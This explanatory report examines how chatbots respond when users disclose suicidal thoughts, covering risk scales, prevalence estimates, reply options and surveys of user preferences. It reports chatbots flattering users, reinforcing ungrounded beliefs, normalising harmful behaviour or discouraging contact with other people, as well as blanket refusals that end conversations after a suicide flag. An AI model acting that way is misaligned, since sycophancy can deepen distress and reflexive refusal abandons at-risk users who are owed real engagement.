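# How a chatbot should respond to a suicidal user when public expectations and clinical evidence disagree

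## What a suicidal disclosure is and what a chatbot can do in reply

A suicidal disclosure is a person's statement that they are thinking about suicide. The listener used to be a relative, a friend, a doctor or a helpline volunteer. In the past few years it has often been a chatbot, a computer program that generates replies to what the user types, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Companies offer these programs as general-purpose assistants and did not design them as treatment, but they still have to decide what the programs do when a user discloses suicidal thoughts. Users, the public and clinicians do not all want the same reply, and the reply people want may not be the one that helps them.

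### Levels of suicidal thinking

Clinicians call thoughts of suicide "suicidal ideation" and grade them by severity. *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (Posner, Brent and colleagues, 2008) sets out the five-level grading that many services use.

| Level | What the person reports | Term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A wish to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up | Passive ideation |
| 2 | Thoughts of killing oneself, without a method, an intention or a plan | Active ideation |
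| 3 | Thoughts that extend to how one might do it, without an intention to act | Active ideation |
| 4 | Thoughts with some intention to act, but no specific plan | Active ideation with intent |
| 5 | A plan, at least partly worked out, and some intention to carry it out | Active ideation with intent and a plan |

An interviewer asks everyone about the first two levels, and about the other three only if the person has had active thoughts. Further questions cover how often the thoughts come, how long they last, whether the person can control them and what has stopped the person from acting on them. The form has a separate section for past attempts and preparations.

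In practice, the step up to level 4 can change a patient's risk category. In *Piloting a Peer Support Program*, a study of support for hospital patients, a recent thought about how to attempt suicide put a patient at moderate risk, while any intention to act meant high risk. Some evidence supports this distinction. *The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2011), a later test of the instrument, found that adolescents whose worst past thoughts had included intent had about four times the risk of a later attempt as those with suicidal thoughts alone. However, the adolescents had all recently made or begun an attempt, so the ratio may not hold for people in general.

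Clinicians use "acuity" to mean how severe and how recent a person's risk is, and level is only part of it. Self-harm or a hospital stay in the past year raises acuity, whatever the person is thinking today. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, write that past behaviour is the strongest predictor of suicide and that most chatbots have no access to it. They add that a person can move towards crisis and back again within a single conversation. Even specialists predict suicide poorly. The primer quotes Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. Posner and colleagues also meant their scale for trained interviewers, who use their own judgment to decide the final rating, while a chatbot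 that sorts users into levels has only what those users type.

### How many people disclose

The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025), which estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the number of weekly users at 800 million, according to Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025). Together, these figures imply 1.2 million people a week. By August 2026 ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, and Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) put the figure at 1.35 million. That calculation still uses the October 2025 rate, so the increase reflects ChatGPT's growth and does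 not show whether disclosure has become more common among its users.

These numbers could be wrong in either direction. The 0.15% covers planning and intent, roughly the top two levels of the Columbia scale. It leaves out users who only wish to be dead, and probably many who have active suicidal thoughts but no intention to act. OpenAI also gives a broader measure, 0.05% of messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent, but there is no way to convert a share of messages into a share of users.

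Detection errors can instead inflate the estimate, because even a good detector produces many false alarms when what it looks for is rare. If 150 users in every 100,000 really do disclose planning or intent, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.2% of everyone else will flag 135 people correctly and about 200 by mistake. These error rates are invented for illustration. OpenAI publishes none for its detector and gives no margin of error for the 0.15%, though it warns that the estimate may change materially as its methods improve. About a million people a week is a reasonable order of magnitude, but it isn't safe to assume much more precision than that.

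### Five possible replies

The message "I'm thinking about killing myself, and part of me wants to do it" comes from a survey in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026). The first half expresses active ideation, which is at least level 2. The second half suggests some intention to act, which would make the message level 4, though "part of me" implies that another part does not want to. The user has not mentioned a plan, past attempts, or whether anyone else is in the house.

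The chatbot can ask more, such as whether the user is safe right now or how close they feel to acting. Gatekeeper training, which teaches lay people to respond to someone who may be suicidal, also starts with questions. In one version, called Question, Persuade, Refer, the trainee asks about suicide, persuades the person to accept help and then connects them to it. Saltz and Leibowicz report that one of the people they consulted wondered whether chatbots could fill the gatekeeper's role.

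A chatbot can refuse to engage with what the user has said. Refusal is the bluntest form of disengagement, which can be polite and also includes changing the subject or ending a reply without inviting an answer.

A chatbot can give the user a crisis line, which is a phone, text or chat service staffed by people. In the United States, anyone can call or text 988 at any hour. Giving a crisis line is one kind of referral, which is any advice to contact a person or service outside the chat. Asking "Is there a friend you could ring tonight?" is also a referral.

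The chatbot can keep talking with the user about the suicidal thoughts, which is called continued engagement. It might ask what happened today or what has kept the user going. OpenAI's approach for ChatGPT also includes grounding exercises, in which the user names things they can see, touch and hear to calm down.

A chatbot can also hand the user off to another person. In a handoff, the chatbot or the company connects the user to somebody or alerts somebody, whereas a referral supplies a number and leaves the call to the user. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed self-harm cases to the police or directly to human support, although OpenAI had announced that it would notify parents or authorities about users under 18. Ateev Mehrotra, a physician and professor at Brown University, told the Associated Press that a doctor who sees a high risk of suicide has a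 responsibility to intervene, even if that means restricting some of the patient's liberty, but that chatbots have no such responsibility.

Real replies combine these. A refusal usually comes with a crisis line. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a Google policy under which Gemini, once it flags a message as probably about suicide, shows crisis resources and does not continue the conversation. ChatGPT may show the same crisis line and keep talking. The two would score the same on a checklist that covers only whether the reply contained a crisis line. But they are very different replies for the user, so a rule has to specify what else the chatbot does, as well as the phone number it gives.

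### Whose views may differ

People at risk, who receive the replies, disagree among themselves. Stacey Freedenthal, a clinical social worker with personal experience of suicidal thoughts, collected several accounts in Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025). One reader credited ChatGPT with saving their life, in part because they could say they were suicidal without anyone calling the police. Another turned to Gemini after relatives had called the police, and was only referred to a hotline. The general public's opinions also matter politically, but many people who hold them are imagining a situation they have never been in.

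Bereaved families often see a chatbot's confidentiality differently. By December 2025, Freedenthal had counted eight families who had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's part in a relative's suicide or mental health crisis. The journalist Laura Reiley, whose daughter confided in ChatGPT instead of a therapist and later died by suicide, discussed privacy, federal regulation and what companies owe their users in an interview with CrisisTalk. A parent in that position may see the problem as the same confidentiality that drew the reader who feared the police.

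Companies write the rules for their chatbots, and they have commercial reasons both to keep a suicidal user talking and to refuse to answer. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) argues that a safer ChatGPT would need to be less engaging and would therefore make less money, so companies may prefer to keep users talking. But they also have reason to refuse, because they fear lawsuits. Mehrotra could imagine cautious lawyers telling a company not to answer anything containing the word "suicide", and thought that would be a mistake.

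Lawmakers can change that balance. Illinois has banned the use of AI in therapy, and California has passed its own law, SB 243. But Miers and Yeh argue in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* that holding companies liable could stop users from disclosing suicidal thoughts and leave them worse off.

Clinicians, whom all the other groups cite, also disagree among themselves. The psychiatrist Allen Frances holds that suicidal patients should not use chatbots, because chatbots tend to validate what users say, which can strengthen self-destructive thoughts. Freedenthal would rather people talk to ChatGPT than to nobody, provided that its makers can train it not to encourage or assist suicide.

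### What counts as clinical evidence

Both of those views are expert opinion. Experts may draw on decades of practice, but a clinician seldom learns how the same patient would have fared under different treatment. People still cite such opinions as "clinical evidence", along with three other things that deserve different amounts of trust.

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to one response or another and compare what happens to them. Chance makes the groups alike at the start, apart from random differences, so a clear difference at the end is probably due to the response. But suicide is statistically rare. Almost 50,000 people in the United States died by suicide in 2023, about 15 in every 100,000. If researchers followed 10,000 members of the general public for a year, they could expect one or two deaths, too few to compare. Researchers therefore enroll people at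 higher risk, or measure something more common, such as suicidal thoughts, attempts or calls to a crisis line. Chatbot trials, however, tend to exclude people in acute or high-risk states, as Varadarajan and colleagues note.

An observational study records what happens without assigning people to different treatments. It can be large and close to real life, but it can also mislead. If users who were shown a crisis line made more suicide attempts than users who were not, the reason would probably be that the chatbot showed it to the people who were already in most danger, though the crisis line could also have done harm.

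A consensus guideline is a set of recommendations that a group of experts has agreed on. One example is safe messaging guidelines, which advise journalists and others on how to communicate about suicide without raising the risk. A recommendation may rest on good trials or only on the experts' agreement, and its wording may not show which.

Strictly, clinical evidence means findings about what happens to people after an intervention, and much of the research on chatbots does not meet that definition. For example, when OpenAI reports that clinicians rated fewer of a new model's replies as undesirable, it has carefully measured expert opinion on many replies, but it has not followed up with users to see what happened to them.

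### Why preference and benefit can come apart

Lay preference is what users or the public say they want, whether or not anyone has shown that it helps. It is easy to collect by asking people. But people judge a reply by how it feels when they read it, and any benefit may come days later. A user who feels relieved after a conversation at midnight might see less need to call a therapist in the morning, or might feel able to make the call, and the user's satisfaction at midnight does not show which will happen.

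Help negation is the name now given to a pattern in which people with more severe suicidal thoughts are less willing to seek help. Rudd, Joiner and Rajab (1995), in *Help Negation After Acute Suicidal Crisis*, studied a narrower case. They compared suicidal patients who completed treatment with those who withdrew once the immediate crisis had passed, either before treatment formally began or within its first two days, and found that those who left early were a high-risk group. Wilson and Deane (2010), in *Help-Negation and Suicidal Ideation*, studied the broader pattern in 302 Australian university students. Students with more suicidal ideation had less intention of turning to family, friends or professionals, and more intention of turning to no one, even when their ideation was below the level of clinical concern. *Suicidality associated with decreased help seeking attitudes in college students*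 reports that, among 24,446 American undergraduates with some history of suicidality, those with suicidal thoughts or an attempt in the past year were less likely to intend to seek professional help.

If this is right, people at the greatest risk will tend to steer away from help when asked what they want. But most of the studies concern young people, and most measure intentions or attitudes at a single moment rather than later behavior. The effect can also be small. In *Suicide literacy, suicide stigma, and help-seeking attitudes among men*, a study at an Irish university, each extra point of suicide risk was associated with attitudes to help that were 0.15 points more negative, on a measure with a standard deviation of 4.5. Among older people, the relationship may reverse. *Suicide Risk Help-Seeking Among Middle- to Old-Age Adults*, a systematic review, lists suicidal ideation and past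 attempts among the factors associated with more help-seeking.

Wilson, Deane and Ciarrochi studied 269 Australian high school students for *Can Hopelessness and Adolescents’ Beliefs and Attitudes About Seeking Help Account for Help Negation?* They found that hopelessness did not explain the students' reluctance to seek help, even though a person who expects nothing to work has no reason to ask. For professional help, the students' beliefs and attitudes about such help did explain it. This makes it harder to treat reluctance as only a symptom. A user may decline a referral because suicidal thinking has narrowed their view or because their last referral ended in a locked ward, and a chatbot cannot tell which from a typed "no".

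Companies also take a risk if they ignore what users want because they think they know better. *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (Psychiatric News, 2021) reports on an analysis of 22 studies, which suggests that about half of people with suicidal ideation deny it when a health professional or researcher asks. Joseph Obegi, the psychologist who carried out the analysis, says that such patients often fear being shamed, accused of seeking attention or sent to hospital. If users come to expect the same treatment from a chatbot, some will stop telling it about their suicidal thoughts.

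## Finding out what users and the public want

To keep users from falling silent, whoever writes the rule needs to know what users want when they tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts. Researchers have rarely asked them. In their 2026 systematic review, *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm*, Kelly, Franz and colleagues were still calling for studies of what the people affected think of the replies. Researchers can read what people have already written about their experiences or ask them directly, and Varadarajan and colleagues did both.

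### What people write unprompted

The researchers started with Reddit, where people post under pseudonyms. They collected 3.3 million posts written between January 2023 and January 2026 from 33 communities, including ones for depression, therapy and ChatGPT. A program compared the sentences in each post with sample sentences about AI use and about severe distress, and kept the 2,008 posts that were similar enough to both. Two of the researchers, one trained in clinical psychology and one in computer science, read 100 of these and labelled what each passage described, such as a fear of burdening others or a chatbot that agreed with everything. After reading 230 posts, the team had 27 labels in eight groups, ranging from people's reasons for turning to AI to their wishes about how it should behave.

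Posts like these are useful for finding concerns that a researcher would not have thought to ask about. One person asked whether triggering a chatbot's safety protocols would ever bring in a human, or whether they could reach someone by phone without going to that extreme. Another said that the chatbot's standard information would make no difference in an acute crisis because they already knew it.

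The posts are much less useful for showing how common each experience is. People who post about their chatbot may differ from people who use one and never mention it. The labels were also hard to apply consistently. When three of the researchers labelled the same posts, their agreement was 0.56 for the eight groups and 0.48 for the 27 labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Varadarajan and colleagues therefore used the labels to decide what to ask in a survey, not to estimate how many users have each experience.

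To check how representative the Reddit posts were, the survey asked participants how well eight short accounts of using AI for emotional support, four of them adapted from Reddit posts, matched their own experience. None of the eight resonated with a majority. Participants tended to recognise the reasons for turning to AI but reject the shame and dependence, so reading only Reddit might make those feelings seem more typical than they are. However, participants who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year identified more strongly with all four Reddit accounts than other participants did. Reddit may therefore be a poor guide to AI users in general but a somewhat better one to the users this rule is for.

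### Who answered, and why they turn to AI

For the survey, the team recruited 202 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. All of them had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. During that year, each had also had suicidal thoughts, self-harmed, received emergency or inpatient psychiatric care, or had symptoms of or treatment for a professionally diagnosed mental health condition. About half (51.5%) reported suicidal thoughts, 37.1% reported active thoughts of killing themselves, and 10.4% had stayed in a psychiatric unit. Most (71.3%) were seeing a therapist or taking psychiatric medication, and only 15.3% had gone the whole year without professional help.

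The researchers asked why they had gone to AI for support, and participants could choose as many reasons as they liked.

| Reason for using AI for emotional support | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Did not want to burden or worry another person | 62.4% |
| Worried about judgment or misunderstanding | 53.0% |
| Had no one they trusted to talk to | 40.1% |
| Could not afford professional support | 30.7% |
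| Could not get professional support soon enough | 29.2% |
| Did not think the concern was serious enough for professional help | 27.7% |
| Feared what might happen if they told a professional | 21.3% |

When participants had to name their single most important reason, 49.0% gave one that concerned other people, such as burden or judgment, and 18.8% gave cost or delay. The gap is partly due to the list, which offered four reasons of the first kind and only two of the second. The average per option was about 12% for reasons concerning other people and 9% for cost or delay. Comparing individual reasons is safer, and twice as many people chose burden as chose cost.

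Other surveys had similar findings. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), for which Leah Ajmani and colleagues collected 53 accounts of turning to AI in a mental health crisis, found that some people turned to it because they feared burdening others. In Verasight's September 2025 poll of 353 people, *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else*, 74% said they would have someone else to talk to if they lost the chatbot, and 17% said they would not. So a reply that assumes the user has just failed to find a therapist will often be wrong. One of Varadarajan's participants feared that going into hospital would leave nobody to look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease. Giving that person a phone number does not address the fear unless somebody also talks with them about the husband's care.

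All of these people had chosen to use AI, which affects their answers. The college-aged counselling clients interviewed for *I Don't Trust AI* agreed almost unanimously that trained humans should handle crises. One of them, called Emma in the study, thought AI was good at following protocol but bad at adapting to the situation. Many of Varadarajan's participants were also in therapy, so being in care does not explain the difference between the two groups. The views of people who use chatbots matter more when deciding what a chatbot should say next, because someone like Emma is unlikely to be talking to one. But a company that wants to know why some people at risk never use its chatbot has to ask people like her.

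### Rated or ranked

Varadarajan and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, the importance of seven qualities in a chatbot that gives emotional support. Honesty about uncertainty and limitations had the highest average (4.46), followed by openness about the limits of privacy (4.34), practical guidance (4.31), respectful pushback (4.21), noticing a crisis (4.16) and asking what kind of help the user wants (4.07). Emotional warmth had the lowest average (3.99).

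Although warmth ranked last of the seven qualities, participants still rated it "very important" on average (a 4 on this scale). They rated each quality separately, so they didn't have to choose between warmth and honesty, and the ranking doesn't show that users want a blunter chatbot. They did reject flattery. Among those whose chatbot had agreed with everything or told them what they wanted to hear, 68.5% said it should not do that, while 81.5% of those who had experienced appropriate warmth said a chatbot should offer it.

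One figure from the same part of the survey could mislead someone writing a rule about referral. The researchers listed fifteen things a chatbot might do, including suggesting professional or crisis support, and asked only people who had experienced each behavior whether a chatbot should do it. In one passage of the paper, 97.9% of those people endorsed referral, but in another, referral is among the behaviors that 72% to 87% endorsed outright.

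A table in the appendix shows where the difference comes from. Of the 178 people who answered, 143 (80.3%) said that a chatbot should suggest such support, 32 (18.0%) said that it depends on the situation, and 3 (1.7%) said that it should not. Without the 32 who said it depends, 143 of 146 people approve, which is 97.9%.

The better figure for support for referral is 80.3%, because it includes in the total the 32 people who answered "it depends", who may have been thinking of the situations that a rule has to tell apart. Four in five is still strong support, and hardly anyone objected. The paper also describes referral as the behavior that participants endorsed most strongly, but helping users organise their thoughts scored higher whether the "it depends" answers are included (87.1%) or excluded (99.4%). The question covered emotional support in general, and many of those conversations will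 have had nothing to do with suicide. Approval also doesn't show that people act on referrals, and participants who had received more such suggestions were not detectably more likely to report contacting a professional.

### Ranking six replies to a disclosure

For suicide, the researchers used a forced ranking. Participants read the message discussed earlier, from a user who is thinking about suicide and partly wants to go through with it, and ranked six replies from most to least appropriate. Three replies lead with crisis resources or a handoff, and three lead with conversation.

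| Reply | Group |
|---|---|
| Show standard crisis resources at once, before going on with the conversation | Resources or handoff |
| Acknowledge the user, then show standard crisis resources | Resources or handoff |
| Connect the user to a human immediately | Resources or handoff |
| Ask a few questions about safety and context, then tailor the resources or next steps | Engagement |
| Ask what kind of help the user wants, and stay present while offering options | Engagement |
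| Keep talking, and give resources only on request or if the user is clearly in immediate danger | Engagement |

Acknowledging what the user said and then showing resources ranked first, ahead of showing resources immediately. Both replies give the same crisis line and differ only in the acknowledgment, which adds a sentence or two, so this is one of the easier findings to put into practice.

Participants were divided on connecting the user to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. Together, these groups make up nearly half of the participants, compared with a third if the ranks had been spread evenly. An average rank would have fallen somewhere in the middle, making this division look like indifference.

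The researchers then asked whether preferences varied with risk. For each participant, they took the average rank of the three engagement replies and subtracted the average rank of the three resource-or-handoff replies. Rank 1 is the best, so a positive score means that the person leaned towards resources and handoff. Scores can range from −3, when all three engagement replies are ranked on top, to +3, when all three resource-or-handoff replies are. Because the six ranks average 3.5, one group's average is half the score above 3.5 and the other's is the same distance below.

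| Participants | Score | Average rank, resources or handoff | Average rank, engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suicidal ideation in the past year | +1.30 | 2.85 | 4.15 |
| Any suicidal ideation in the past year | +0.54 | 3.23 | 3.77 |
| Two or more risk markers | +0.07 | 3.47 | 3.54 |

People without recent suicidal thoughts clearly preferred resources and handoff. People with two or more risk markers had almost no preference, with a score of +0.07, and on average ranked the two kinds of reply about equally. Varadarajan and colleagues correctly point out that the wish for escalation is weakest in the group for whom clinical guidelines would most strongly recommend it. But the score doesn't show that this group opposes escalation, so it doesn't support a rule that keeps crisis lines away from people at high risk because they don't want them.

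Engagement and referral also overlap in this list. The first two engagement replies include resources or options, and the third does not. Someone who ranked all three at the top may have been happy to receive a crisis line, as long as the chatbot asked a question or two first.

Most people at high risk may not much mind which reply they get, or some may strongly want a handoff while others strongly want to keep talking, so that their preferences cancel out in the average. The split over connecting the user to a human makes the second explanation more plausible, although that split was measured in the whole sample. If people are indifferent, the company can choose whichever reply works best, but if they are strongly divided, any fixed reply will be wrong for many users, which gives the chatbot a reason to ask what they want.

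The study does not establish why the preference is weaker among people at higher risk. Help negation could explain it. But people with a longer history of suicidal thoughts are also more likely to have called a crisis line or been hospitalized, and some may be judging from that experience. The survey compared different people at one point in time, so it does not show that anyone's preference changes as their risk rises.

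The average score also depends on who is surveyed. If everyone completed the ranking, the whole sample averaged about +0.9, which looks like a clear preference for resources and handoff. A company that surveyed all its users, most of whom have no suicidal thoughts, would probably get a score nearer to +1.30. It could accurately report that its users want the chatbot to lead with resources, but the score would mostly reflect the preferences of people who will never receive the reply.

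### What the general public thinks

Larger surveys cover the general public but ask different questions. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, 36% said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for support with depression, 17% said they do more to help, and 33% were not sure (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*). Opinion was similarly divided on loneliness and more evenly divided on stress. Pew did not ask about suicide or what a chatbot should say. Respondents who think chatbots hurt depressed people might want them either to refuse such conversations or to handle them better.

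One in five adults under 30 say they get emotional support from chatbots, a larger share than among older people (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Adults under 30 are also the most likely to say that chatbots do more harm than good for depression, at 41%, compared with 32% of people aged 65 and over. But 46% of the older group were not sure, so the difference mainly reflects that more young people have an opinion. Among the people who took a side, 36% of those under 30 thought chatbots do more to help, compared with 20% of those 65 and over.

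Public worry puts pressure on companies, whatever people want a chatbot to say. YouGov's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI exacerbating mental health problems* found that this concern was growing in spring 2026. DOAR (2026), a firm that advises lawyers on trials, surveyed 1,010 people eligible for jury service and found that two-thirds supported holding companies liable for suicides related to chatbots.

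For *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues surveyed 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 in October 2025. The sample came from a commercial panel and matched the population on age, sex, race and ethnicity, but it was not representative. The researchers randomly assigned each person to imagine having either a mental health concern or suicidal thoughts, then asked everyone to rate seeking help from a human professional and from AI on nine pairs of adjectives, such as useless and useful. On a seven-point scale, seeking help from a professional scored 1.7 points higher than seeking it from AI for a general concern and 2.0 points higher for suicidal thoughts. People who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year also rated professionals higher.

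Heavy users of AI, unlike other participants, rated it about as highly as a human professional for a general concern. When they imagined having suicidal thoughts, they too rated the human higher. Heavy users were people who used AI for their mental health every day, or for longer sessions several days a week, and people with suicidal ideation had more than twice the odds of being among them. Only 99 participants were heavy users, and they were split between the two scenarios, so the result needs replicating. But it suggests that even people who rely heavily on AI do not see it as the best source of help in a suicidal crisis.

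This does not contradict the ranking of six replies, because Ueda and colleagues asked about the source of help, while Varadarajan and colleagues asked about the chatbot's next step. A person can think a psychologist would help more than a chatbot and still not want the chatbot to connect them to a stranger at two in the morning.

The Japanese survey *AI or Human Support for Suicide Prevention* asked 1,024 adults with severe psychological distress whether they intended to use a crisis chat, with either a human or an AI, when they felt suicidal. Similar shares would use a human chat (21.3%) and an AI chat (19.5%), and the two groups largely overlapped, with 15.6% willing to use either. Offering AI as well as human chat would have added only 3.9 percentage points to the share who would use a crisis chat. Most respondents (74.8%) would use neither.

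That last figure suggests that a new service may not reach people who avoid the existing ones. However, the question was about a crisis chat, which people have to look for and which is labelled as a crisis service. Someone who mentions wanting to die while asking ChatGPT about a work problem hasn't decided to use a crisis service, so we can't tell from the survey how many people would disclose suicidal thoughts to an ordinary chatbot.

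### Imagined, remembered and current crises

None of the people in these surveys answered during a suicidal conversation. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to imagine that "someone" had made the disclosure and to judge which replies were appropriate. Many people would give a stranger a crisis line first because it seems responsible, but would want something different for themselves. Researchers would learn more about what users want by asking, "If you had typed this, which reply would you want?" Even then, calm participants would have to guess what they would want when distressed.

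One way to get closer to what users want is to ask people about a crisis they have been through. In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026) asked people detailed questions about past suicidality or self-harm, partner violence, or substance misuse. They turned each person's answers into a short anonymous case description and asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet to suggest immediate actions, write a supportive message and propose follow-up questions for each case. Each participant then rated the response to their own case from one of the two models, chosen at random.

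In the suicide and self-harm group, 36 people took part in this second stage. Of these, 31 (86.1%) agreed with the actions the model suggested, but only 23 (63.9%) thought its message would have made them feel understood. At least eight people therefore agreed with the advice but didn't think they would have felt understood. Across the whole study, some participants called the replies generic or robotic. A company that asked users only whether they agreed with the recommended action would miss these problems.

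The group was small, so the true share who would feel understood could plausibly be anywhere from about half to four-fifths. The models date from 2024, and current ones write differently. The 2024 models were also responding to a tidy third-person case description, which participants rated as only moderately accurate, at 3.14 out of 5. The researchers had good reason to exclude anyone currently in crisis, but this meant that everyone who rated the replies had come through the crisis and was looking back.

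Memory also affects which crisis people describe. Ajmani and colleagues asked participants to choose the most memorable time they had turned to AI in a crisis and to say how satisfied they were with it. The most memorable conversation may be one that went unusually well or badly. Someone who was shown a crisis line and closed the window without much reaction is unlikely to choose that occasion.

A larger survey from Microsoft Research may fill some of these gaps. Its recruitment page, *Designing appropriate crisis management strategies for AI*, describes an hour-long survey of about 400 American adults with lived experience of suicide or self-harm on how a chatbot could support them. The results do not appear to have been published by early December 2026. Much of the same team has since written a position paper, *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*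 (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), which argues that chatbots should stop avoiding people in crisis. It cites Ajmani's finding that most participants wanted as much help as possible, including referrals, but does not report the new survey.

The first thing to check when those results come out is who counted as having lived experience. Microsoft's definition includes people who have been close to someone with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They don't need to have used a chatbot for support themselves if they can speak for someone who has. A mother who has lost a son and a man who talks to ChatGPT about his own suicidal thoughts could both qualify. Both have relevant views on the rule, but they may well disagree about confidentiality, so an average of their answers would be hard to interpret.

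### Satisfaction and safety

Even a survey that asked the right people about the right moment would measure what they thought of a reply, not whether it kept them safe. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that young people find text-based crisis services staffed by humans helpful, and that these services reduce distress in the short term. But there is not enough evidence to say whether they reduce suicidal thoughts or behavior, even though they exist for this purpose and researchers have studied them for years. A high satisfaction score for a chatbot therefore does not show that it prevents suicide.

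Among Varadarajan's participants, 74.8% found their conversations with AI helpful or relieving often or very often, and only 3.0% found them harmful that often. Yet 54.0% said that a chatbot had, at least rarely, encouraged or normalized a harmful behavior, discouraged them from talking to other people or reinforced an ungrounded belief. Reinforcing an ungrounded belief was the most common. Among people with active suicidal thoughts, 66.7% reported at least one of these experiences, as did 19 of the 21 people who had been in a psychiatric unit in the past year. People with and without suicidal ideation reported much the same benefits, so a company that tracked only how helpful users found its chatbot would have missed that suicidal users reported these experiences more often.

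These are people's own recollections, which can be wrong in either direction. Someone may call a belief ungrounded only after recovering from it, and someone whose belief the chatbot is still reinforcing may not notice. The recollections also do not show that the chatbots made anyone worse, since people who are more unwell may bring up more dangerous subjects.

Of the eight goals the researchers asked about, avoiding suicidal or self-harm urges was where AI fell furthest short of what people wanted. Of the 107 participants who considered this goal very or extremely important, 65 said AI helped them with it often or almost every time, and 42 did not.

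## The first reply: asking about suicide or refusing to talk

A chatbot can help someone resist suicidal urges only if its maker lets it talk about them. Many people would hesitate to allow this because they believe that asking about suicide can put the idea into someone's head. If they are right, a chatbot should never raise the subject and should say as little as possible when a user does.

### How many people think asking is dangerous

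Nicholas, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2020), in *Belief in suicide prevention myths and its effect on helping*, surveyed 3,002 Australian adults by telephone and found that 30.5% agreed that asking someone about suicide could make them start thinking about it. Men agreed more often than women, and people with suicide prevention training agreed less often than people without it. Respondents who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year agreed about as often as everyone else, so first-hand experience doesn't seem to dispel the belief. The belief may also affect what people do, since it was the myth in the survey most consistently linked to whether people asked a friend or relative in distress about suicidal thoughts and plans.

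People who work in care are often unsure too. In *Suicide myths and preparedness to help among staff*, Doering, Asteberg and colleagues (2026) put a similar statement to staff in Swedish home care services and care homes. Of those who answered, 21.8% agreed and 37.3% were undecided. *Cross-sectional study of attitudes about suicide among psychiatrists in Shanghai* used the opposite statement, that talking about suicide with someone would not bring on suicidal behavior. Only 37% of the psychiatrists and 13% of members of the public agreed. Some of the others had no opinion, so not all of them thought talking was dangerous.

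In a survey of 170 German primary-care physicians, 23% said they would not assess suicide risk in elderly patients with depression because doing so might encourage suicidal thoughts. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) cites the survey.

### What happens when researchers ask

Dazzi and colleagues looked for studies that had tested the fear and found 13 papers, published between 2001 and 2013. None reported a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people asked about them. In the largest comparison, 1,172 high-school students answered questions about suicide and 1,170 did not. Two days later, those who had answered were less distressed than the others.

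A later review, *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (DeCou and Schumann, 2017), pooled 13 articles and found no significant harm from asking. Another, *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018), pooled 18 studies and found a small benefit. Suicidal ideation fell by 0.13 standard deviations, which would be 1.3 points on a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 10. The odds of suicidal behavior were 0.71 times those in the comparison groups. If 4 in 100 people in a comparison group attempted suicide, that ratio would mean about 3 in 100 among those who were asked.

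Neither number is good evidence that a question about suicide protects anyone. According to The Mental Elf's *Asking about suicide does not cause harm, in fact it may help*, a summary of the review, the fall in ideation came from studies that measured the same people before and after. Suicidal thoughts rise and fall, so some people who feel bad when a study begins will feel better later whatever the researchers ask. Studies that compared people exposed to suicide-related content with people who were not, covering seven samples and 7,398 participants, found no effect on ideation. The result for suicidal behavior comes from this stronger kind of study, but the review counted information and discussions about suicide as well as questions. The 13 papers that Dazzi and colleagues reviewed are similarly mixed and include a school prevention program and telephone counselling.

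A more recent review, *What's the harm in asking?* by Cappelli, Polihronis and Cloutier, looked only at the effects of asking. It pooled eight studies that compared people who were asked about suicide or self-harm with people who were not, and found no significant effect on suicidal thoughts and behavior, self-harm or distress. The reviewers called for more randomised trials with a low risk of bias before drawing a firm conclusion, because a non-significant result does not rule out a small effect.

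An average can also hide people who got worse. One study in Dazzi's review followed 63 women with borderline personality disorder and a history of suicide attempts, and measured how suicidal they felt before and after each assessment. Their ratings rose in 16.4% of the 764 sessions and fell in 17.5%. *Suicidal ideation and research ethics committees*, a letter replying to Dazzi and colleagues, objects that researchers can never rule out that a participant will decide on suicide after being asked. That is true, but another person might die because nobody asked. A rule for a million users a week has to be based on what usually happens, and on average asking does not seem to make people more suicidal.

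### When a machine asks

In most of this research, interviewers, clinicians or school staff asked the questions. A chatbot's question is probably most like the automatic phone prompts that some researchers use to track participants' suicidal thoughts through the day.

In *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, Kivelä, Fiß and colleagues (2023) sent prompts four times a day for three weeks to 82 people who were having suicidal thoughts. Participants' mood ratings did not get worse, but when asked afterwards, 22% said that taking part had worsened their mood and 18% said it had affected their suicidal thoughts. These reports were more common among people with more severe symptoms, who are also the most likely to need to be asked about suicide.

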